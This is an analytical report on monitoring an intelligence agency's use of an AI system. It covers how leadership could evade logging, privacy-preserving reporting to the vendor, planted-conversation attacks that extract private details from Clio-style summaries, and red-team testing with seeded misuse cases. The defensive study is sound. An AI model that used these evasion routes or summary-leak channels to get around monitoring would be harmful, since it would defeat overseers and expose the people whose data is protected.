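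The legal reasoning may itself be secret. Laperruque notes that the executive has never published its rationale for buying such data, and that no independent court has ruled on it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) warns that AI analysis of purchased data could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any current law. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that the department can also rewrite many of the rules itself. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed. If so, a reviewer would have to judge each use by the rules of early 2026, even if the department has since replaced them.

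Mass surveillance might be detectable from its scale. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post from March 2026, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak argues that safeguards need not be perfect to prevent it, because someone would have to get around them many times without being noticed. A commenter replied that the individual requests could look like ordinary data analysis, so nobody would need to trick the safeguards. He doubted that OpenAI had even a 50% chance of preventing lawful mass surveillance if the department wanted to carry it out. The commenter has the better argument about single exchanges, but the scale would still show in the volume of traffic. Profiling 20,000 people one at a time would add 8% to the example system's weekly traffic. A backlog of documents to summarise could add just as much, so reviewers could treat such an increase only as a reason to ask about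 it.

Even a list of accounts may not be enough to tell whether the Pentagon's intelligence agencies are staying off OpenAI's service. Laperruque asks what would stop such an agency from having another office run a task on its behalf. The account list would still look correct, and the prompt would not have to mention who wanted the answer.

When an assistant is used for weapons work, most of the facts needed to detect misuse emerge after the exchange. Suppose an officer asks the assistant to rank 40 buildings by how likely each is to hide a missile launcher. The ranking could go into a briefing or become a target list. On the blog Windows on Theory, Barak writes that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets, and that this would first require very extensive testing. OpenAI's contract forbids the system from taking over decisions that need human approval under law or policy,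 but the approval happens in another system, perhaps days later.

A record of the approval would help only a little. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, where operators spent less than a minute on each proposed target and one described his role as a stamp of approval. If the agency gives each ranking an identifier and also records it in the approval system, reviewers can see how long each officer took and how often he rejected a building. Forty approvals in 20 minutes with no rejections would be good grounds for an inquiry, but taking two days over them would not prove that anyone had thought about them.

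### When the leadership directs the misuse

This section has so far assumed that the agency wants to find misuse. Suppose instead that its director orders an unlawful search programme. He can ask the agency's lawyers to approve it, exempt the office running it from the classifiers and transfer a reviewer who objects. Because the agency holds the weights, its technicians could also run a second copy of the model without logging.

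The insider threat rules give little protection here because they rely on the head of the agency. The minimum standards make agency heads ultimately responsible for the programmes, and the head also designates both the officials who run them and those who review them. The executive order requires the interagency bodies to consult an agency's head before examining its systems. Relying on the head is reasonable when the suspect is a spy, because the head presumably wants to catch the spy.

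The order forbids programme staff to try to detect or deter disclosures that whistleblower law protects, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. An employee who types a complaint at her desk is using a machine that records her keystrokes and screen, and she has to trust the people who hold the recordings.

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI raises similar doubts. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the department uses the technology. An anonymous former Pentagon official wondered whether even a one-star general could report an abuse without being moved to another post. This is one person's worry, but escalating a report does depend on people whose careers the leadership controls.

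| Possible remedy | What it adds | How the leadership could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the agency holds the daily hash | Proof that someone altered the log later | Leave some accounts out of the log from the start |
| The inspector general holds a second key, needed to delete logs | Deletion requires two offices | Press for a new inspector general, whom the president can appoint |
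| Cleared vendor staff read flagged exchanges | Readers whom the director cannot transfer | End their access, or exempt an office so that its prompts never reach them |
| The weights run only on machines that confirm logging is on | No unlogged second copy | Refuse the condition, or use another model |
| Reviewers can report directly to a legislative committee | Readers with power over the agency's budget | Withhold records, or rely on a majority that supports the programme |

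The fourth remedy is the only one that deals with an unlogged copy. It is probably the hardest to obtain because it would give the vendor a technical lock on the customer's system, and the D.C. Circuit has already accepted less than that as a supply chain risk. Vendor staff also have few options if they find misuse. They cannot discuss it with colleagues who lack clearance, and a procurement lawyer quoted in the discussion of Barak's post says a contractor usually cannot end a government contract even if the government breaches it.

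The example agency adopts the first two remedies, lets a legislative committee hold the hashes, and admits outside inspectors. These measures make a secret programme harder because more people have to cooperate or fail to notice. But if the director left 300 employees out of the log from the first day, every hash would still match. An inspector would have a better chance of finding them by comparing the log with the building's login records, which would show 300 people who come to work every day but apparently never use the assistant.

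## Reporting out without raw data

In a normal week, the example agency's reviewers confirm four cases in which an employee used the assistant to look up a private individual without an authorised reason. One week they confirm 20. (The example system and its figures are invented.) The vendor could help by improving the classifier or the model, but it cannot see the 20 exchanges, so the agency has to decide what it can send instead.

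### What the agency could send

The releases below run from the least to the most revealing.

| Release | Example | Use to the vendor | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat, a regular signal that the system is running | "In service, week 31" | Notices an outage | When the agency was without the assistant |
| Pass or fail | "Misuse below the agreed limit: no" | Knows that it should ask | That the agency has a problem |
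| Noisy count | 22 cases | Sees a large rise | Roughly how big the problem is |
| Exact count | 20 cases | Sees small changes too | One person's conduct, if someone can compare it with other exact figures |
| Cluster summary, a short description of many similar exchanges | "Staff looked up people unconnected with any case" | Learns what the misuse looks like | What staff work on, and sometimes a name |
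| Rewritten incident | An invented exchange that causes the same failure | Can reproduce the failure | Any detail the writer failed to disguise |

Types of report can be ranked by how much they reveal only when they cover the same subject. An exact count of server restarts reveals much less than a noisy count of prompts about one country. On an air-gapped network, even the heartbeat, the regular signal that the system is running, has to be carried out on disc, so a missing one may mean that the system has failed or just that the courier is late.

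### Minimum group sizes

If a report lists one case of an employee searching for a former partner, in an office of 12, the colleagues can probably guess who it was. The simplest protection is to release figures only for groups of at least k people. It takes four steps:

1. Software sorts the exchanges into groups, for example by office and type of misuse.
2. It counts the different people in each group. Counting exchanges is not enough, because one person may have sent all of them.
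3. It withholds every group with fewer than k people.
4. It checks that nobody can recover a withheld figure by subtraction. If the agency reports 20 cases in total and 17 for all offices but one, the missing office had three.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI published results about ChatGPT use only when they covered at least 100 users. This method requires trusting the person or program that does the counting, because they see the raw data. A large group also offers little protection if one attacker controls most of its accounts, and none if everyone in it did the same thing. For example, if all 60 analysts in an office asked about one country, the figure reveals what each of them works on.

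### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what leaves. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the usual definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

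Epsilon (ε) measures how much a release can reveal, so smaller values are more private. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in the examples here. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so a release could raise someone's estimate of the chance that a certain analyst was among the cases from 50% to at most 62%.

To release a count, the agency first works out Δ, the most one person could change it by. A program then adds random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a scale of Δ/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 · Δ/ε.

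If one person can change the count by 1, the noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the rise from 4 cases to 20 shows clearly. If the vendor treats any figure above 12 as a warning and the true count stays at 4, the noise causes a false warning about once in two years. A week with 20 cases triggers the warning 99% of the time.

If one person can change the count by 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 28, which hides the rise. A week with four cases would then trigger the warning about a third of the time, and a week with 20 cases would have a 31% chance of getting a lower published figure than a week with four.

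The agency can keep the noise small by counting people rather than cases, so that each person adds at most 1 to the total. But if two employees committed ten offences each, the count would be two, which is lower than in a normal week. A count of people works well for detecting misuse that spreads through an office, but it can miss a few heavy offenders. The agency has to choose between counting people and counting cases before it sees the data, because a choice made afterwards could reveal something about the data.

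The vendor must trust the agency to add the noise honestly. An official who disliked a figure could redraw the noise until it produced a low one, and the vendor could not tell. The example agency therefore has a program draw the noise once and keeps a record inside its own environment for auditors.

### How regular reports use up the budget

Each release reveals a little more about the same people, and the values of epsilon add up. If an employee could appear in the count every week, 52 weekly releases at ε = 0.5 add up to 26 for the year. e^26 is nearly 200 billion, so the guarantee no longer limits anything in practice. For example, if the true count stays at four all year, the average of the 52 noisy figures is off by only about 0.4.

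The total depends on whether the guarantee covers a person or a single case. Each case falls in only one week, so if the agency protects cases, the total stays at 0.5. But an employee who offended every week would get very little protection. Urania, Google's system for summarising chatbot use, has the same weakness because it protects each conversation separately, and people usually have more than one. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to later work.

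Suppose the agency wants to protect people and allows a total epsilon of 2 a year. It can divide this budget in several ways. The table assumes that each person counts at most once per report and that the cases come from different people.

| Reports | Epsilon per report | Standard deviation of the noise | Count before and after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.04 | 37 | 4 and 20 |
| Monthly | 0.17 | 8.5 | 17 and 87 |
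| Quarterly | 0.5 | 2.8 | 52 and 260 |

Weekly reports are useless on this budget. Monthly reports show the rise easily, although the vendor may learn of it several weeks late. Reporting a weekly pass or fail based on the same cases to avoid this delay would draw on the same budget. Separate counts for other types of misuse would also draw on it if one employee could appear in several of them.

The agency may start a new budget each January, but the privacy losses from earlier reports still add up. After five years, the total for someone who worked there throughout is 10. There is no agreed limit for this total, and Annamalai and colleagues list choosing a budget among the obstacles to using differential privacy at scale.

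### What noise cannot hide

Differential privacy protects individuals. A classified fact often concerns a whole group, and the noise does nothing to hide it.

Suppose the agency moves 300 analysts to a new operation, and the number of staff who ask about a certain country each week rises from 40 to 340. If each person counts once, the noise at ε = 0.5 still has a standard deviation of 2.8, so the agency might publish 338 instead of 340. Nobody could tell from that figure whether a particular analyst was involved, so the guarantee would hold, but any reader would know that something had begun. For a group of k people acting together, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε, which is 150 for these 300 analysts. To hide the operation, the agency would need noise in the hundreds, which would also hide almost everything the vendor wants to know.

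The misuse count has the same problem. The noise protects the 20 employees, but it still reveals that misuse has risen fivefold, which officials may consider a vulnerability worth classifying. If the true count of 20 is secret, a noisy count of 22, give or take a few, is secret too, so before anyone adds noise, officials should decide whether the true count may leave the environment.

Noise works much better for a hospital, which must protect individual patients' information, than for a chemical company, whose competitors do not care which chemist asked a question.

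### When harmless items reveal a secret together

In March, the example agency reports that its use of translation has tripled. In April, it asks the vendor to fix errors in one rare language. In May, it reports that its busiest hours have moved to the middle of the night. None of these is sensitive alone, but together they suggest a new operation in a country where people speak that language and it is daytime during the agency's night. Obama's order lets officials classify such a compilation, but a reviewer who sees only the May report has no reason to object.

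Subtracting one exact figure from another can also reveal a figure that was not reported. If one report gives 250,000 prompts for the whole agency and a support request mentions 236,000 for all offices except the newest combined, the newest office sent 14,000. Adding noise to both figures would obscure a difference of one or two people, but not one of 14,000 prompts.

A reviewer cannot check every combination of released figures. Forty figures make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and outsiders can add job advertisements, budgets and news reports. Starting from the facts that must be protected is more practical. The example agency keeps a classified list of these facts, such as "a new operation has started", and a ledger of everything it has ever released. Before each release, a reviewer checks, for each fact on the list, whether someone with the whole ledger and the new item could infer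 it. This still depends on the reviewer's imagination, and on someone remembering to add new operations to the list.

### Adding up figures from several sites

Suppose three hospitals use the same vendor's model. The vendor wants to know how many cases of a certain failure they had in total, but none of the hospitals wants to disclose its own number. Secure aggregation lets the vendor calculate the total without seeing any hospital's number. If the numbers are 4, 7 and 9, the vendor learns only that the total is 20.

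1. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99. A and B pick 31, A and C pick 58, and B and C pick 12.
2. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it. A gets 4 + 31 + 58 = 93. B gets 7 − 31 + 12 = −12, and C gets 9 − 58 − 12 = −61.
3. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, like a clock, so B sends 88 and C sends 39.
4. The vendor adds 93, 88 and 39 to get 220, which wraps round to 20. The random numbers have cancelled out, and 20 is the sum of 4, 7 and 9.

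Each number the vendor receives looks random. Real systems use much larger numbers and generate new random ones every time. They also need a way to recover if a hospital drops out, because its random numbers would otherwise stay in the sum and make it meaningless.

The hospitals have to trust one another not to collude. If A and B share their counts, they can subtract them from the total and learn C's. Everyone also has to trust that each hospital entered its real count, since the method would hide a false one too. The total is exact, so a group that also wants to protect individual patients needs to add noise to it.

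A single agency has nothing to aggregate, but ten agencies using the same assistant could mask their counts so that the vendor sees only the total. This could hide which agency had a problem, which differential privacy cannot do. If misuse jumped by 16 cases at one agency, the vendor would see only a rise in the total. The masked counts would still have to leave classified networks, and security officials would probably insist on cryptography approved for classified information.

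### Protected hardware and attestation

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. They can also produce an attestation, a cryptographic statement about exactly which program is running. A data owner can use the two together like this:

1. The vendor publishes a program that, for example, reads exchanges and outputs only a noisy count. The data owner inspects the code and calculates the program's hash.
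2. The processor loads the program into the sealed area, calculates its hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The data owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with the one from the first step.
4. If both match, the data owner sends the program the key to decrypt the data.
5. The program sends out its result, and the sealed area disappears when it stops.

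In 2025 Google described provably private insights, a system of this type that it used for its Recorder app. The phone encrypts the data, a language model inside protected hardware sorts each item into categories, and the system releases only totals with differentially private noise added. Google published the code so that outsiders could check which program was handling the data.

The owner no longer has to trust the vendor's staff, but must trust the chip's manufacturer, the people who inspected the program and the tools that built it from source code. An attestation confirms which program is running but not that it works properly, so a program with a flaw that lets raw text into its output would still pass attestation.

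For classified data, sending encrypted exchanges to a vendor's machine is unlikely to be acceptable, however well the machine is sealed. The example agency could instead run the agreed program on a sealed machine in its own environment and send the attestation out with each count. The vendor would then know that the agreed program had produced the figure and that nobody had redrawn the noise, but not whether the program had received the full log. The agency would also have physical access to the machine, and researchers with such access have repeatedly extracted secrets from this kind of chip, so the attestation is good protection against a careless official but weaker against a determined agency.

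### Cluster summaries

Cluster summaries are attractive for monitoring because they can reveal kinds of misuse or failure that nobody expected, whereas counts cover only what someone thought to measure.

The best-known system is Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. As Annamalai and colleagues explain, a small language model first reduces each conversation to a short description that leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar descriptions and removes small groups. A larger model writes a title and two sentences for each remaining group. Another model rates the result for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio drops anything rated below 3. Each layer is meant to catch identifying details that the previous one missed, but nobody can calculate how much still gets through.

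Summaries that quote their sources can leak private data. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained planted strings. When the summaries included example quotations, those for 50 of the 52 clusters revealed at least one string. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, because each summary quoted so little, but a single leaked address can be enough to identify someone.

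Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and ran software to remove anything that looked like an identifier. No planted string got through. The threshold removed 22 of the 54 clusters (41%), but these held only about 7% of the planted strings, so it removed many topics and little of the traffic. This works poorly for an agency looking for misuse, which is usually rare. The result also overstates how well the defence works, because the list of patterns to remove included ones that resembled the planted strings. The test did not look for descriptions that identify someone without a name or number.

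Names are harder to remove than email addresses because they don't follow a pattern. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. A model may take Albanir for Albania, for example. Twelve language models detected these names 20–40% less often than common American first names. Clio became up to four times as likely to let the name through when the text also included something like an instruction, such as a request to keep a word unchanged, even though nobody in the test was attacking the system. An intelligence agency's archive is full of foreign names, and its code names may be ordinary words that no general-purpose tool would remove.

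Deliberate attacks do worse damage. Annamalai and colleagues ran their own copy of Clio on about 1,000 real chats and added 100 artificial medical chats as targets. The attacker could add conversations and read the published summaries, and knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. With Qwen models, the attacker could confidently name the disease in up to 65% of the target chats, and those answers were almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the figure was 17%. Larger collections were safer, at least with Claude models, where an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded in 26% of cases among 1,000 chats and in 2% among 100,000.

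Of 163 summaries that exposed a disease, Clio's privacy rating marked none as unacceptable and gave the top score to more than half. Its stated reasons were that age, gender and common symptoms were too general to identify anyone.

Anthropic has some evidence on its side. In August 2026 it opened the system to outside researchers in a pilot, and reported that independent testers had been unable to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the testers did not consider an outsider who plants conversations. Anthropic questioned how feasible such an attack would be, and on a service with millions of conversations the attacker might have to plant a very large number. Still, 2% of targets is a lot if the targets are patients or informants. (Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of the attack, the study of names and *Urania*, so the case against Clio and the proposed alternative partly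 come from the same place.)

An employee at the example agency could also use free-text summaries to leak secrets. His prompts influence a summary's wording, so the summary could carry a secret across the air gap to an accomplice who reads the vendor's reports. Fixed labels can carry much less information. In its study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI sorted conversations into predefined categories, with up to 333 per classifier, and one choice among 333 conveys only about eight bits.

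### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Urania adds differential privacy to this kind of summary. It finds the centres of the clusters with a noisy algorithm, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, and skips any cluster whose size is too small after noise is added. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each conversation in a sample. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A model writes the summary from those keywords alone, so nothing it writes can weaken the privacy guarantee.

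The protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those of an unprotected system. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the unprotected system's topics. At the strictest, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total epsilon of 5, including the keyword list, so a single report would exceed a yearly budget of 2. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the unprotected system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

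When a language model compared the two kinds of summary, it chose Urania's in 62–70% of cases. But both kinds scored poorly when the model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the missing detail more than the model would.

The noise did help against the attack. The attacker's confident guesses had been right every time against Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues set ε to 25, at which the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, those guesses were right only 15–51% of the time, depending on the model family. At ε = 50, they were right 58–100% of the time.

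Google has since used Urania in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which analyses what people ask its image generator, Nano Banana, to make. The researchers could not look at individual images or conversations. Urania suits the study of broad trends in a very popular product, where losing small topics hardly matters. It has a further limitation when used to find faults. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes another differentially private method, notes that most existing work releases noisy counts for one attribute at a time. A vendor might learn from such counts that long documents have become common and that errors have risen, but not that the errors occur in the long documents.

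The example agency therefore keeps cluster summaries inside its own environment. Its reviewers read them to look for new kinds of misuse. If they find one, an analyst writes a general description of it by hand for the vendor.

### Rewriting an incident

Sometimes the vendor needs an example it can run. Suppose an analyst asked how much an informant's company had paid a shipping firm. The figures were in a table that continued on a second page without repeating its headings, and the assistant added up the wrong column.

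Blacking out the names is risky, because Pham and colleagues' results suggest that software will miss some of them, and the remaining figures might identify the payments anyway. The agency's staff instead write down what caused the failure, put the original away and build a new example from that description. They might invent a two-page table of school lunch costs with the same layout. They then run the table through the assistant ten times. If the assistant never adds up the wrong column, they have left out something that matters and have to try again. Rewritten examples work well for faults in layout or length, but badly when the subject itself causes the failure, for instance when the model misunderstands a weapon's classified name.

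### Release review

Every release from the example agency goes through the same checks:

1. The person who prepares it states where each figure comes from and why the vendor needs it.
2. Software compares it with a fixed template. A misuse count must be a whole number from 0 to 999, and the file may contain no extra fields, comments or hidden metadata.
3. A second employee recalculates the figures from the logs.
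4. A classification reviewer checks the release against the list of protected facts and the ledger of past releases.
5. The cross-domain solution or the officer with the disc transfers exactly the file that the reviewer approved, which the receiving side confirms by its hash.
6. The agency enters the release in the ledger. If the reviewer refused something, the ledger records the reason.

A monthly report with a few numbers takes perhaps an hour to review. Rewritten incidents take much longer because the reviewer has to read every line and may need help from the office whose work the incident concerns.

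Automation could speed up part of this work. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force has 180 days to introduce a limited version, overseen by the under secretary for intelligence and security. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was rolling out the system by late November.

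*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that hundreds of officials can decide that information is classified. According to an Air Force notice, their outdated tools lead to high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for these original classification decisions.

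A release reviewer, by contrast, applies such decisions to a particular document. A reliable central reference would still help, because a reviewer at a Pentagon agency could look up whether an assistant's error rate counts as secret instead of guessing. Reviewers who have to guess usually refuse, because they get into trouble for leaks but seldom for withholding harmless figures.

Software can repeat a mistake very quickly. If it wrongly cleared one page in 10,000, it would release 14,000 sensitive pages from the paper backlog alone. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce labelling errors, but he worried that the system might misclassify sensitive information and share it without anyone noticing. Lawrence adds that faster declassification may help an adversary piece secrets together from separate releases. A tool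 that checks each item individually would approve the March, April and May reports about translation, the rare language and the night-time traffic. To catch that combination, the software would need the ledger and the list of protected facts, but a list of what an agency most wants to hide would be a very attractive target for spies.

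## Testing the monitoring with simulated misuse and attacks

After a quiet month, the example agency cannot tell whether its staff behaved well or its monitoring missed what they did. To find out, it has to commit some misuse on purpose and count how much of it the monitoring catches. A seeded case is an artificial instance of misuse or failure that testers plant for this purpose. A red team is a group of testers who play the part of the wrongdoer or attacker. (The example system and all its figures remain invented.)

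### On the real system or on a copy

In an on-site exercise, four cleared testers spend two weeks inside the agency's protected environment, using ordinary staff accounts to put the assistant to forbidden uses. They work against the real archive, classifiers and reviewers, so they can find faults that exist only there. For example, one office's prompts may never reach the log, or referrals may go to the inbox of someone who has left. The testers' notes have to stay inside the environment, because a list of what the monitoring misses would help anyone trying to evade it.

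The vendor can also build an unclassified copy of the system on its own premises. It installs the same model, search software and classifiers, then adds 40,000 invented documents and 300 invented users with job titles, projects and access rights. Its engineers can read everything, run 10,000 variations of one kind of misuse overnight and change a classifier the next morning. They can also run tests that would be too risky on the real archive, such as adding documents that contain instructions to the assistant.

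| | Cleared testers on the real system | Vendor's unclassified copy |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real documents, staff and reviewers | Depends on how well the vendor imagines the agency's work |
| Cost in the example | 320 hours per exercise, plus clearances | 1,500 hours to build, then little per round |
| Secrecy | Findings leave only through release review | Vendor can use the findings freely, but they could help someone evade other customers' monitoring |
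| Good at finding | Gaps in the log, slow referrals, reviewers who dismiss real cases | Weak classifiers, unusual wordings, the effects of a damaging attack |
| Likely to miss | Anything too rare or too risky to try in two weeks | Faults in the agency's own permissions, archive and habits |

Using the copy first makes sense because cleared testers are scarce, and they should not spend their two weeks finding weaknesses that the vendor could have found overnight.

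### Checking the copy without seeing the original

A copy is useful only if it resembles the agency's system, which the vendor cannot see. The agency can release a few coarse figures, such as the share of prompts by task and the average number of documents per answer, and the vendor can adjust the copy until it matches them. The agency also keeps some figures back, because a match the vendor was aiming for proves little. The vendor sends its invented prompts, documents and logs to the agency on a disc, and staff there calculate the withheld figures for both systems. They tell the vendor only how many figures matched.

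The false-alarm rate is probably the most useful figure to hold back for checking the copy. At the agency, the first-stage classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate prompts. If it wrongly flags only 0.05% on the copy, the invented users send too few legitimate prompts that resemble misuse, perhaps because none of them studies weapons smuggling. The vendor could then make the classifier much more sensitive on the copy without overwhelming the reviewers, and would report a catch rate that the agency could not match on its own traffic.

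The agency can also train a small program to tell real prompts from invented ones. Staff should first replace names and code words, because otherwise the program could succeed by recognising those alone. If the test uses equal numbers of real and invented prompts, 50% accuracy would mean the program was guessing. The result is one number, which the agency can round before release.

The agency's system and the copy can have the same share of translations and the same share of long documents even if only the agency's translations tend to be long, so it helps to run matching seeded cases on both and compare the catch rates. With 60 cases on each system and catch rates near 85%, a difference of up to about 12 points could be due to chance, so this check would detect only a poor copy.

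### Planting the cases

The example agency runs its tests in rounds of 12 weeks:

1. The test team chooses scenarios from past cases, from the agency's worst fears and from suggestions by people who do not work on the monitoring. It includes failures, such as an answer that cites a report that does not exist.
2. It writes down what will count as a catch. For misuse, this is a referral within 30 days.
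3. Volunteers from different offices enter the cases from their own accounts, about five a week. Reviewers know that the agency runs such tests, but not when, or which cases are artificial.
4. The inspector general's office holds the list of cases. It stops a referral before anyone questions a volunteer, and removes seeded cases from the misuse figures that leave the agency.
5. The test team records how long each catch took, and where in the process each missed case dropped out.
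6. The agency corrects the monitoring, and the team writes new cases for the next round.

Reviewers normally see about 23 real cases of misuse a week among 500 alarms. Adding five test cases a week is unlikely to attract attention, but adding 60 would. Volunteers make better test users than invented employees because a reviewer who looks up the user will find a real person with a desk and a manager. In snooping tests, the volunteer searches for a colleague who has agreed to it, so that the test does not invade anyone's privacy. The team plants at least one case in every office, which also checks that the log covers every office.

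To simulate failures, the team runs a faulty version of the serving software on a spare server that only test accounts can use. This keeps bad answers from reaching analysts, though the model might detect the test.

In its first round of misuse cases, the agency gets these results:

| Scenario | Planted | Flagged by the first classifier | Kept by the second stage | Referred by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
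| Looking up a private person | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Collecting files unrelated to the job | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| One forbidden request split over several days | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 |

Each stage missed three cases, so retraining the reviewers alone could have saved at most three of the nine. Most of the missed cases were requests split over several days. The obvious fix is to have the second stage read a user's last two weeks of exchanges together.

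The reviewers referred 51 of the 60 cases, in a median of three days. If the nine they missed count as slower than all the others, the median for all 60 is four days.

### What 51 out of 60 means

The catch rate is 51/60, or 85%. Another 60 cases of the same kinds would give a somewhat different result, and the Wilson interval estimates how far off the figure might be. If p is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

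[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the monitoring catches 51 of 60 simulated cases, its estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 92%. The agency can use this rate to estimate how much real misuse there is. If reviewers refer 21 real cases in a typical week and the monitoring catches 85% of real cases, the true number is about 25. It would be about 23 at a detection rate of 92% and about 28 at 74%.

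The interval treats the 60 cases as independent. If the team wrote six scripts and made ten cases from each by changing the names, the classifier would probably catch or miss all ten versions of a script together, so the real uncertainty would be much larger.

Even if the monitoring later catches 300 seeded cases in a row, its miss rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same 3/n rule used for the acceptance test. With 25 misuse prompts a week, a 1% miss rate would leave about 13 undetected each year. At five cases a week, the agency would also need more than a year to plant 300, and if the classifiers changed in that time, the early cases would have tested a different system.

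Both calculations hold only for misuse that resembles the seeded cases. The team cannot draw a random sample of real misuse, because that would require a list that includes misuse nobody has noticed. Past cases are biased because they include only misuse that somebody caught. If real misuse were 50% requests split over several days, 30% looking people up and 20% collecting files, the results above would imply an overall catch rate of 67%, which is below the interval's lower bound. Even that figure is uncertain, because the rate for split requests comes from ten cases and could be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Seeded cases also provide no evidence about kinds of misuse the team did not think of, however many the team runs.

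Reporting the catch rate for each scenario is therefore better than relying on the total. It also makes sense to plant more cases of the kinds that would do the most harm, even if those kinds are rare.

After the agency corrects the monitoring, it can replay the nine missed cases to check that the correction works. It cannot use them to estimate the new catch rate, because it adjusted the system to catch them. If the monitoring then catches 56 of 60 new cases, or 93%, the gain of eight points could still be due to chance. To detect a rise from 85% to 93% with 80% power, the agency would need about 239 cases in each round. That would be 20 a week, nearly as many as the real cases, so the agency should expect to judge progress over several rounds.

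### The Pentagon's crowdsourced pilot

The Pentagon has run an exercise similar to a test on an unclassified copy, though it tested models rather than the monitoring around them. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) describes a pilot by CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, and Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system. They used three popular language models to summarise clinical notes and to give medical advice as a chatbot. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias and told participants to invent cases instead of using patient data. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty.

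The participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Officials gave few details beyond saying that some of the biases concerned demographics. They did not say how many attempts the participants made, so we can't calculate a failure rate. It is also unclear how many of the potential problems were real.

The method is still useful for building a copy. Clinicians know what a realistic case looks like and could write one without revealing anything about a patient. The example agency's analysts could likewise invent prompts for the vendor, although each prompt would have to pass release review. The Pentagon planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for assessing future vendors and tools, and to write a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises.

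### DARPA's cleared red team

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, designed its SABER programme around security-cleared testers who work on site. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or controlled physical settings, so the risks to systems on a battlefield remain largely unknown. The programme covers self-driving ground vehicles and drones, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models.

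The programme was to last about two years, with one nine-month round for ground vehicles and another for drones. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, planned four experiments per round, the first of which sets a baseline. He scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to one. By the fourth experiment, R should be 40% above the baseline. If the weights are equal, an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, and T and C are 0.5 and 0.4, then P is 0.6 and R is 2. If a better attack cuts the speed to 6, R rises to 2.5. But R also rises to 2.5 if the speed under attack stays at 12 and the attack becomes quicker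 and cheaper to create, with T at 0.35 and C at 0.25. Anyone using such a score should therefore look at P, T and C as well.

Practical requirements make on-site testing expensive. According to DARPA, each event lasts at least seven days, and every participant needs a SECRET clearance or higher. A lead contractor must be able to store secret data before it wins the work. Contractors can do much of their research unclassified between events, possibly on a substitute system, but they may publish only after DARPA has reviewed the text.

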